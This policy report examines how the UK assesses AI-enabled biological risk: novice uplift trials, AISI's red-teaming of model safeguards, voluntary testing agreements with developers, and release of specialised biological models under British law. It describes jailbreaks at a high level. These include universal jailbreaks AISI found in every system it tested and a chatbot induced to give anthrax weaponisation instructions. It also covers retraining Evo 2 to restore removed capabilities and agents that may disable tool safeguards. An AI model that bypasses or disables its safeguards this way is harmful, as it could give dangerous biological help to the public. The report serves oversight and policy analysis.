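In November 2026, researchers at RAND and SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, published an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models had often given wrong advice. Tacit knowledge was therefore not the only barrier, although the earlier result had at first seemed to support the older view that it is what protects the public from novices with chatbots. In the paper's illustration, a model from mid-2025 recommends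 the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model gets both right.

Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong sequences and materials for DNA assembly. As a result, participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. In AISI's agent tests, models had shown a similar weakness. They could retrieve DNA sequences but struggled to put them together correctly. AISI's tests and the trial contradict each other less than the headline figures suggest, because the high scores came mainly from questions and written plans, while the trial required a particular kind of design work at which the models were weak.

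The trial's result may not hold for newer models, because wrong advice was an obstacle as well as lack of manual skill. Developers can correct wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models had become more accurate by 2026. Novices would still have to do the laboratory work, so only a new trial could show whether better advice helps more of them succeed. But the null result is now more than a year old, and the models tested had a fault that newer ones seem to have partly overcome.

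The trial was easier than a real attempt to make a weapon in some ways and more restrictive in others. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did the tasks separately, with some of the DNA work simplified. Someone acting alone would have to set up the laboratory, get the materials, carry out the whole process and then spread the agent effectively. Peppin and colleagues had urged researchers to study this whole sequence, not only the model's knowledge. But a determined person might have longer than eight weeks, work more than four hours a day and learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

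It is also unclear how much uplift would be dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. This prediction is a judgement, but it gives a rough sense of scale. A fivefold uplift is well above the largest effect that is plausible given the 2025 trial's results.

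The UK government's July 2026 warning about wider access to high-risk research covered both skills and knowledge. For AI, AISI's results support the part about knowledge. The evidence on skills is much weaker, with only signs of modest help from models that are now out of date. This justifies repeating the trial with current models, though a repeat would not on its own show that novices can now make dangerous viruses.

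### Testing the safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests from the public, even those the models may be able to answer. Some also add separate systems that monitor conversations and block harmful answers, or look for malicious users and ban them. AISI tests these safeguards by having its own experts try to get around them, which is known as red-teaming. The experts look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. AISI tells the company what it finds so that the company can fix the problem.

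AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025. The main sign of progress is that jailbreaks now take much longer to find. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, using requests related to biological misuse. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the second's. Biological misuse is one of the best-defended areas, and the same model's safeguards can be much easier to get past on other subjects.

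The time AISI's experts take to get past a model's safeguards is a useful measure, but it needs careful interpretation. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop such an attack. But a novice could use one that somebody else has published, and AISI's quick success with the first model relied on a weakness that was already public. AISI also points out that an answer that breaks the company's rules may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. In the 2025 trial, the wrong advice came from models with their filters off, so getting past a safeguard doesn't guarantee useful help.

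The safeguards also vary widely between companies. Simple, widely known methods broke the safeguards on some recent models, while others took specialists many hours to break. AISI found almost no relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, and attributed the difference mostly to how much effort the developer had put into safeguards. Companies with weak safeguards could therefore improve them, but more capable models won't automatically be better protected.

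Open-weight models are harder still to protect. AISI cites outside estimates that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, even strong safeguards on a closed model delay wider access to its abilities by less than a year. AISI argues that the delay is still useful because governments can use it to prepare. In biology, its value depends on how quickly they can improve DNA screening and disease surveillance, which usually change little in a few months.

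More recent reporting suggests the basic position hadn't changed by spring 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), first published by *The New York Times*, describes AISI's red team getting an unnamed chatbot to produce instructions for making anthrax as a weapon. It also reports that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. These findings don't show that the instructions would have worked.

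### What AISI keeps private

AISI publishes trends but withholds much of the detail. The December 2025 report doesn't name the models or their developers, and it omits the content of high-risk tests and some of the methods used. Its biology section doesn't give the number of participants in the novice studies. The Star reports that AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. AISI does name models in some of its published results on cyber capabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

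AISI says it withholds the details of high-risk tests to prevent misuse, and this is a persuasive reason not to publish the tests themselves. A good set of questions about making a pathogen, with marked answers, would help someone who wanted to make one. Publication could also make the tests less reliable, because developers train models on text from the internet, and a model might learn the published answers and score well without being more capable.

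There is also a practical argument for discretion. AISI has no regulatory power, and companies might be less willing to let it test their models if it published every weakness under their names. Naming a poorly protected model could also direct attackers to it. For safety reasons, *The New York Times* agreed not to name the chatbot in the anthrax test.

But the secrecy also has drawbacks. Outside scientists can't judge whether AISI's questions are a good measure of danger, or whether the experts who set the baselines knew the right subjects. Because AISI mostly reports the best score at each date, readers can't tell whether a result applies to one model or to most. Members of Parliament can't find out which companies neglect their safeguards, so those companies face little public pressure to improve. Independent checking is more important because the government is using this evidence to decide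 whether it needs new legislation.

The risk of misuse is a much weaker reason to withhold basic facts about the studies with people. Knowing how many novices took part, or what share of each group succeeded, would not help anyone make a pathogen. Hong and colleagues published their numbers, their main measures and a frank account of the trial's weaknesses after an advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts had considered the risks of publication. AISI could do much the same without releasing its questions or naming any models. It said in December 2025 that it aimed to make more of its laboratory results available, and the most useful results to publish first would be the success rates for the groups with and without AI.

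## On what terms do developers let the UK government examine and use their models?

AISI needs developers' consent to run its most useful tests. Anyone can test a chatbot once it is on sale, but only the developer can hand over a model before release or supply a version with its safeguards switched off. No UK law requires a company to do either, so AISI works through voluntary agreements. In September 2026 the US government reportedly asked two of the main developers to withhold new models from AISI, and British ministers negotiated for several weeks before announcing that AISI could test the latest models.

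### The written agreements

The UK government's access to developers' models began as a political promise. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, a group of governments and leading AI companies backed a plan to test new models before and after release. The plan wasn't legally binding and didn't specify which models the companies would hand over or for how long.

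Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had allowed AISI anything close to testing before release. That June, Anthropic let AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. By the end of the year, AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Ministers and companies have since put more of the relationship in writing. These are the main public texts:

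| Text | What the companies agreed that bears on testing |
|---|---|
| Bletchley testing plan, November 2023 | To work with governments on testing new models before and after release |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | To set limits on acceptable risk, consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and, in the extreme, not release a model that exceeds the limits |
| Anthropic's memorandum with the government, February 2025 | To keep working with AISI on capabilities and security risks; most of the text concerns AI in public services |
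| OpenAI's memorandum with the government, July 2025 | To share technical information with AISI on capabilities and security risks, alongside plans for investment and public services |
| Google DeepMind's memorandum with AISI, December 2025 | To share models, data and ideas for joint safety research |

A memorandum of this kind states intentions, and a court would not normally enforce it. None of these texts gives AISI a right to see a particular model, a minimum time to test it, or a say in whether the company releases it.

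The Seoul commitments come closest to a rule about release, but they let each company set its own limits and judge whether a model exceeds them. Under the commitments, a company should consider results from outside evaluators, including its "home government" (the government of the country where it has its headquarters) and other bodies which that government thinks appropriate. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the home government is the US government, so even the written terms made AISI's role in testing American models depend partly on its approval.

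The agreements that govern the testing itself are not public. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that AISI "maintains long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Outsiders don't know how much notice a company must give, which versions of a model it must supply, what AISI may publish afterwards or whether a company has to explain a refusal. They therefore can't tell whether a company that withholds a model has broken its agreement.

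### One test, from access to release

The best public description of a test on biological misuse is a September 2025 post by OpenAI. AISI looked for ways around the safeguards against such misuse in the model GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer.

OpenAI gave AISI much more access than a customer would get. The testers could use prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed. They could read the internal reasoning of the models that monitored for dangerous requests, which helped them see why an attack had worked or failed. OpenAI also switched off particular safeguards so the testers could probe the others separately.

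The work began in May 2025, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and three before it released GPT-5. That is fairly long by industry standards, but OpenAI has no publicly known obligation to allow as much time for its next model.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said it responded by fixing software faults, changing how it enforced its rules and training its classifiers on the attacks. AISI could then look for weaknesses again.

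OpenAI alone decided whether the improvements were good enough. It released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and AISI had no power to delay either. AISI can only try to persuade developers, whereas a drug company can't sell a new medicine in Britain until the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has licensed it. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so finding one evidently isn't enough to keep a model off the market.

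Ministers have no more power here than AISI. A minister can ask a company not to release a model but can't order it not to (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

The testing can still serve a purpose. Narayan, quoted in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said the aim was to work with developers to find weaknesses and "fix them before they are widely used". OpenAI's account supports him, and a company has an interest in learning of a fault before its customers do. But OpenAI wrote that account itself, and neither side has published the vulnerability reports, so readers can't check how serious the faults were or whether any remained when the products went on sale.

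### The interruption of September 2026

The arrangement still seemed to be working in June 2026. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was among a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). But the US government was already becoming more protective. Earlier in the year it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV Profit.

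On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners. American bodies had tested the model beforehand, but AISI had not. ITPro reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. De Zoete told Byrne that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so at this stage the problem did not extend to every American developer.

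On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. According to the sources, foreign partners would get their turn after American officials. Because AISI tests models before release, a long enough delay would have the same effect as a refusal.

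A senior US official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access to Mythos, Fable and Astra, unless US officials had finished with those models in time for AISI to test them too. The policy may have been new, or officials may have begun to apply an existing one more strictly.

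The reason for the decision on Mythos 5.1 is even less clear. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to NDTV Profit. UK officials who spoke to the Financial Times saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. If that was the cause, the decision was at least partly Anthropic's own, but it could equally have been an early result of the White House policy.

Narayan announced the resumption in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that AISI was now evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". By his account in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the resumption came after British officials had spent weeks talking to the US government and the companies, including at the United Nations General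 Assembly in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

News organisations described this as a reversal, and LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* called it the end of a White House ban. But the minister said he had worked to "retain" access, and The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Mythos 5.1 is the only exclusion the British government has confirmed on the record.

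AISI's test of Gemini 4 Argon does not prove that it had regained the access it lost, because Gemini is Google's model and the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list the other models, say whether AISI had seen Mythos 5.1, or publish any terms. Nobody outside the talks knows whether the US government gave up its claim to test first, shortened its reviews or made an exception for Britain.

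When reporters asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He added that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models, which at the time meant those of October 2026. The next generation may need another round of talks.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

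Twelve days after that speech, the government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which relies on the same companies but will use their models to defend against disease.

The Lab is the centre of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports that £100 million is for the Lab and £65 million is for disease surveillance and for medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, against priority pathogens. The initiative also involves UKHSA, Dstl and the Animal and Plant Health Agency.

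The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the Lab as having up to £300 million behind it, but two-thirds of that is support in kind from OpenAI and Anthropic. The partners have promised different things, in wording of varying firmness:

| Contributor | Promise to the Lab |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million of public money |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, and trusted access to its most capable relevant models |
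| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and dedicated technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaborations; it "will look to provide" trusted access to Gemini and specialised science models |
| Basecamp Research | Access to its AI-biology models and technical expertise |

In *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, Stan (2026) stresses that the companies are not giving cash. The Lab can't use Anthropic's model credits, which are prepaid use of its service, to hire virologists, equip a laboratory or buy a competitor's service. Credits probably also cost the companies less than their face value, because the companies set the prices that determine it. The government's £100 million is the dependable part of the budget.

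The access may be more useful to the Lab than the credits. Safeguards that block dangerous questions about pathogens can also block a vaccine researcher who has good reason to ask them. Trusted access is meant to solve this by placing fewer restrictions on vetted users, and OpenAI will provide it through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. *OpenAI Launches Rosalind Biodefence Programme Offering Free GPT-Rosalind Access* describes the programme as giving selected government agencies and developers who work on pandemic preparedness free use of GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that OpenAI does not offer to everyone.

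Of the four partner companies, only Basecamp Research, based in London, works mainly on AI for biology. Its models could suit some of the Lab's work better than a chatbot would. Basecamp also gives the Lab a supplier that American officials can't easily cut off, although its models can't replace the large general-purpose ones.

The Lab's remit is defensive. Besides its initial work on detection, vaccines and treatments, it will help the MHRA prepare for health emergencies and decide how to regulate medicines that AI has helped design. Its broader mission covers preventing biological threats, including those that AI makes possible, so it could later study safeguards for specialised biological models. But the Cabinet Office has not promised such work or given the Lab a role in testing models for their developers.

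The Lab will be an independent non-profit, which will give it some distance from ministers, and the government hopes to attract philanthropic money as well. A scientific advisory committee will support the Lab, but the Cabinet Office had not named any members when it made the announcement. It also did not explain how the Lab would handle conflicts of interest, or what would happen to a project if a company withdrew its model halfway through.

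Those questions matter because the same few companies now deal with the government in several roles. AISI looks for faults in their models, the Lab will build its work on those models, and other parts of government want their investment. People also move between the two sides. Reid points out that Matt Clifford, who welcomed the Lab on behalf of Anthropic, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. These ties give officials more to lose from a quarrel with a developer, and a stronger reason to say publicly how they keep the testing separate. They don't show that a company has influenced a test result.

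### Cooperation, compulsion and what the interruption showed

The argument for cooperation is that it gives AISI more useful access than a law would. A law could oblige a company to hand over a model, but the OpenAI test also depended on much else, including unfinished safeguards, the reasoning of monitoring systems and engineers willing to switch things off on request. The useful material changes with every model, so Parliament would struggle to list it in advance. A company facing an inspector might also let its lawyers answer and provide only the minimum. It would have less reason to show unfinished work, so the government might learn of problems later than it does now.

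Developers that want to find their own weaknesses have a reason to cooperate with AISI, which offers them free testing by specialists. NDTV Profit calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. AISI's American equivalent receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

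That incentive is weakest where the public most needs the testing, because a developer that has spent little on safeguards may prefer not to have experts look at them and can simply decline. Woollacott reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, objected in October that developers were under no obligation to accept testing. Even when a developer is willing, AISI has a reason to be tactful about its current model, because it needs the company's permission again for the next one. No public evidence shows that AISI has softened a finding, but it publishes so little about individual models that outsiders would struggle to notice if it had.

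In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the government's task with regulating factories in the 19th century. He said early laws to protect child workers achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created an inspectorate in 1833. He used this to argue for expert institutions as well as laws, and AISI is a good example of such an institution. But the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, while AISI has the expertise but no equivalent right to examine developers' models. The comparison therefore supports giving AISI legal powers more strongly than Narayan seems to have intended.

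The interruption supports the warning about dependence in one respect. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test, and AISI had no means of objecting. After almost three years of cooperation since Bletchley, AISI had no right to the model or, apparently, even to an explanation.

It is much less clear that a British law would have prevented this. The answer depends on who was behind the Mythos decision, which has not been explained. If it was the White House, a legal duty to share models with AISI would have forced Anthropic to choose between British law and a request from its own government. The company would probably have given way to Washington, because its staff and computers are in the US and it has most to lose there. British ministers could have responded by keeping the model out of the UK market until AISI had tested it. That would have penalised British users as well as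 Anthropic, and it would have done little to stop someone abroad from using the model to design a pathogen that could spread to the UK. If Anthropic made the decision itself for commercial reasons, a legal duty would have had much more effect.

The resumption of access is better, though limited, evidence for cooperation. Ministers announced it less than three weeks after the launches of 22 September, and enforcement through the courts would hardly have been faster. But goodwill between AISI and the companies had not prevented the interruption, and according to Narayan, ending it took diplomacy with the US government as well as the developers. A voluntary agreement with an American company now seems secure only as long as the US government allows it, a point missing from most arguments about whether the UK should trust developers or compel them.

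After another interruption, AISI could still test closed models through the public service once they were released, as any customer can, and download open-weight models without permission. It would lose access to versions with safeguards removed and the chance to have faults fixed before the public could exploit them. This loss would be serious in the case of biological misuse, because someone who obtains working instructions in the first week after release still has them after the company fixes the model.

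The government could also reduce the uncertainty without legislating. It could publish the standard terms of the testing agreements and ask each developer to promise a minimum testing period and a written reason for any refusal. These steps would not bind the White House, but Parliament would find out when a company had withheld a model.

The approach was still voluntary at the end of November. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's expertise for independent evaluation of their models. He announced that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. If the United States signed it, the compact could give AISI a stronger claim to see American models, but the Associated Press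 reports that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

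## Who decides how a specialised biological model is released in Britain?

The developer almost always decides. Universities make most of the specialised biological models that are publicly documented, and a university group can normally put its model online without asking anyone in government. Funders attach conditions to their grants, and some criminal, pathogen and export laws may affect that decision, but Parliament wrote none of those laws with AI models in mind.

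### How many of the models are risky

When Halstead reviewed the subject, nobody had published a risk assessment of biological tools. He suggested that governments start by searching the scientific literature for signs of dangerous capabilities, which is safer and cheaper than trying to make a model produce something dangerous. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience took a similar approach in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, published in September 2025.

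*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) assesses 57 tools chosen from 1,131. A literature search produced 890 of these, experts suggested another 196, and targeted searches added 45. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of 1,107. The index team shortlisted 367 tools that might be at the frontier of their field, then picked the 57 for full assessment, aiming for a mix of tasks, technical designs and capabilities that someone could misuse. These tools fall into eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design, genome design and predicting the properties of pathogens.

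RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* scored 57 tools on how much their capabilities could help with misuse and on how mature and available they were, then used the combined scores to sort them into three bands. It rated 13 as Red (high concern) and 15 as Amber (needing case-by-case follow-up). The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools had capabilities such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

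Thirteen of the tools assessed (23%) were Red. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* counts eight of them as open source, which matches the 61.5% that Chan and colleagues report as fully open.

The 23% figure describes a hand-picked group of leading tools, so it is a poor guide to how many of the 1,131 are dangerous. The share of Red tools that are open may also mislead, because availability appears to be part of the score, which would make an open tool more likely to be rated Red. Chan and colleagues report a result that avoids this problem, which is that there was no correlation in the index between a tool's capabilities for misuse and how accessible it was. If developers were routinely holding back their riskier models, the more capable tools should have been harder to get.

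A Red rating is a reason to examine a tool more closely, and Zakaria recommends urgent hands-on testing of the priority tools. The rating does not mean that anyone has used the tool to make a weapon, or could do so. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then worked in a laboratory. They also note that predicting a property, designing a protein and making a viable organism are separate achievements, and that a newly made organism would need traits such as efficient spread to be dangerous on a large scale.

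The field is also changing quickly. According to Zakaria, most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and the 57 came from 24 countries. British rules would therefore apply directly to only some of the tools that a person in Britain could download.

### How often developers add safeguards

The most widely repeated figure on safeguards comes from a separate survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, compiled information on more than 360 biological models and found safeguards in fewer than 3%. They counted filtered training data, risk evaluations, refusals of dangerous requests and access controls as safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the result as 3% of 375 tools.

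*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a later and larger survey by Epoch AI, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024 and finds documented safeguards in 3.2%. More than half of the models with safeguards are leading general-purpose models. Among the other models surveyed, the share with safeguards is 1.4%, or roughly 17 models. Only 2.5% of all the models have a documented risk assessment, and most of those are also general-purpose.

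These percentages may be slightly too low. Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of the information from scientific papers, and its staff checked every model recorded as having safeguards but not every model recorded as having none. Developers may also have taken precautions that their papers don't mention. Even so, safeguards would still be rare unless the true share were many times higher.

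It is harder to say how worrying this is, because many biological models need no safeguards. A model that predicts how well a drug sticks to its target, for example, would not obviously help someone cause a pandemic. The risk index found that about half of even the leading tools needed no immediate action. The share of high-risk tools without safeguards would be a more useful figure, but Epoch AI leaves details of individual models' safeguards out of its public database and provides them only on request. Villalobos and Atanasov did find that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

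Existing safeguards are often weak once a model's weights are public. Researchers used the genome model Evo 2 to help design working bacteriophages. Its developers had left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it further on data from 110 such viruses, and the altered model gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity, as Chan and colleagues report. The experiment shows that leaving data out does not reliably keep a capability out of an open model.

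Epoch AI found that developers had released open weights for about 23% of models, which qualifies Halstead's earlier judgement that the vast majority of leading tools were openly downloadable. The risk index has a higher figure, with at least one open component in 82.5% of its 57 tools, but a component can be code or data, and the index looked at leading tools while Epoch AI also counted many obscure ones. Withholding the weights is less of a barrier for biological models than for chatbots, because about 46% of the models in Epoch AI's survey came with their training data and 28% with their training code, and most were small enough for a modest research group to retrain.

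### Agents that can run the tools

For now, the difficulty of using specialised models limits who can misuse them. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested how far general-purpose agents might remove that obstacle. Seven leading models were first asked to pick the right tool for a job. Many scored around 80% when the question described a function, such as designing a protein. All did worse when the question described a realistic scientific project and the model had to work out what kind of tool it needed.

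The researchers then gave the agents simplified tasks with two real tools: EVEscape, which predicts mutations that help a virus evade immunity, and ESM3, which designs proteins. The agents had to navigate each tool's code, work out what information it needed and run it. They could often do this, but most could not do so consistently. Many failures came from mishandling data or from mistakes while working alone. Success also varied by protein, and giving an agent more biological detail did not reliably help.

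Agents like these also have clear benefits. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, which helped junior researchers plan successful gene-editing experiments. The RAND tests covered only the first steps and did not check whether any design would work in a laboratory. Lee and colleagues concluded that agents may make the tools easier for non-experts to use and that researchers should now test the agents' design abilities.

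The refusals may be the most relevant result for release decisions in Britain. Closed general-purpose models frequently declined tasks that involved viral proteins or other risky subjects, so the company behind the agent controlled some uses of a tool that someone else had released freely. This protection disappears when the user runs an open-weight agent that doesn't refuse.

The Frontier Model Forum expects agents to weaken access controls on specialised models as well. An agent might use published papers and open software to reproduce part of what a restricted tool does, or help restore a capability that the developer had removed. The Forum cites RAND experiments suggesting that safeguards inside a biological tool are unlikely to be enough on their own, because an agent may ignore or disable them. It recommends adding checks on the agent, such as logging and human review of risky work.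 Its members could add these checks to their own products but cannot monitor everyone else's tools.

### Whether AISI tests specialised models

AISI does not appear to have published a test of a specialised biological model. Even the plasmid tests in AISI's trends report measured how well a general-purpose agent used biology software, not what the software could do. Halstead noted that the institute supported work on the risks from biological tools but had released little about it.

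The government has had a published basis for testing specialised biological models since 2023, when Britain and other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit. The declaration describes frontier AI as including narrow systems with harmful capabilities, alongside general-purpose models. AISI would not need anyone's consent to test an open biological model.

The obstacles to testing are practical. To find out whether a design tool can produce a more dangerous virus, testers might have to make the virus and study it, which Halstead considered costly and highly risky. There are also more than a thousand tools, and most come from developers with no dedicated safety staff to receive AISI's findings. AISI may have done some of this work in private, as it does with other high-risk research, but no such work has given university scientists a public standard for deciding what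 to release.

RAND is building a partial substitute, the Risk Index Observatory, which will track new tools as they appear, publish summaries and give trusted governments more detailed assessments. Officials could then learn of a worrying tool earlier, though often after its release.

### Two developers with British links

Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 openly, but in May 2024 it set tighter terms for AlphaFold 3, which it built with Isomorphic Labs, its London-based sister company. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and potential drugs. Google DeepMind said it had consulted more than 50 experts, and it kept the model on its own computers. Scientists could use it free of charge for non-commercial research through a website, the AlphaFold Server, which limited how many predictions they could make each day.

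*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the full code, and hundreds of scientists signed a letter objecting that they could not check or build on the work. Google DeepMind then promised to release the model for academic use within six months. In November 2024 it published the code and began giving the weights to academics who applied. The company decides which applicants to accept and bars commercial use.

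*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on AI regulation in the UK, includes an option similar to these terms, which is to give unrestricted access only to researchers with relevant expertise. But safety was probably not the only motive for the terms. Isomorphic Labs uses AI to discover drugs, so a ban on commercial use also protects its business. Access depends on academic affiliation and non-commercial purpose, and neither shows whether somebody can be trusted with a dangerous tool.

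The case also shows how little control one developer has over access. In the same month that Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's weights to academics, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy that anyone could download and use commercially. Predicting the shape of a molecule is mostly useful for medicine, so this was not a security failure. But if AlphaFold 3 had been dangerous, its restrictions would have delayed wider access by only about six months.

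Basecamp Research, also in London, has taken a more commercial approach. It collects genetic data from environments around the world, under agreements that share benefits with the places the samples come from, and uses the data to train its EDEN models. Chan and colleagues report that EDEN has designed enzymes for inserting genes at chosen points in a genome, as well as small proteins to kill microbes. In experiments, 97% of these proteins showed activity. Basecamp has obvious commercial reasons to control who uses EDEN.

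Basecamp can sell access, share a model with chosen partners or publish the weights, and no British rule requires it to choose a particular option or explain its choice. Basecamp has promised to give the AI Biosecurity Lab access to its models, but the Cabinet Office did not specify in its announcement whether the Lab will hold the weights or send requests to Basecamp's computers. If the Lab holds the weights, it will have to protect them from theft and decide which visiting scientists may use them.

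In both cases the company or a sister company had something to sell, so it had a commercial reason to restrict access, which caution also favoured. A university group usually gains more from openness, because other scientists cite and improve a model they can download, and journals often ask for the code.

### What existing law would do about a university's model

Suppose a group at a British university trains a model on the sequences of several dangerous viruses. The model predicts which mutations would help those viruses escape the immune system, and the scientists want to use it to design longer-lasting vaccines. They post the weights on a public website, although they know that a stranger could use the model to look for a more dangerous virus.

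| Law | What it controls | Intent or knowledge required | Does it reach the posted weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Act 1974 | Biological agents and toxins without a peaceful justification; weapons and equipment designed for their hostile use | For transfers of an agent, having reason to know of a harmful use is enough | Almost certainly not |
| Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, Part 7 and Schedule 5 | Listed pathogens and toxins, and some of their genetic material, held on premises | None for the basic duties | No |
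| Export controls | Listed goods, software and technology sent abroad; unlisted items meant for weapons | None for listed items; for the rest, awareness, suspicion or official notice | Possibly, but the point is unsettled |

#### The Biological Weapons Act 1974

The 1974 Act bans anyone from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining a biological agent or toxin of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification. The ban also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

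A file of weights is not an agent or a toxin. A prosecutor might try to call it equipment, but the university designed it for vaccine research, not hostile use. Even a model built for weapons work would not fit the definition easily, because the Act refers to equipment designed to *use* biological agents, which suggests a sprayer more than a computer program.

In 2001, Parliament made it an offence to pass on an agent or toxin while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone is likely to keep or use it for a purpose that isn't peaceful. The threshold is fairly low, so a careless scientist who meant no harm could be guilty. But the offence covers only the agent or toxin itself, so a scientist who sent a suspicious stranger a model for improving a virus would not be guilty under this offence.

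The Act applies more readily to the person who downloads the model. Anyone who used its predictions to make a virus for an attack would clearly be breaking the law. If they had only designed the virus on a computer, a court might treat that as part of "developing" a biological agent, or it might require some physical work first. No reported British case appears to have settled this.

The university could in theory be liable for assisting a crime. The Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime if you intend to assist it, or if you believe that someone will commit it and that your act will help. Knowing that one of many thousands of strangers might misuse a model is not enough.

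The Terrorism Act 2000 covers information more directly, making it a crime to collect or possess, without a reasonable excuse, information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist. Courts have not tested whether model weights count as such information. Since 2019, the Act has expressly treated academic research as a reasonable excuse, but this would not protect someone who downloaded the model to plan an attack.

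#### Part 7 and Schedule 5 of the 2001 Act

Part 7 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 covers the security of premises that hold the dangerous pathogens and toxins listed in Schedule 5. Occupiers must notify the Home Secretary before keeping or using anything on the list. The police can then ask who has access, inspect the premises and require better security. The Home Secretary can bar a particular person from access to the material or order the occupier to dispose of it.

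None of this requires proof of bad intent, which makes Part 7 useful for prevention. But it applies to physical substances. The university's modelling group can train the model on published sequences, so it may never have handled a virus and would then have nothing to report. If another department in the same university keeps a listed virus, the police can check that laboratory's security, but this gives them no power over the model.

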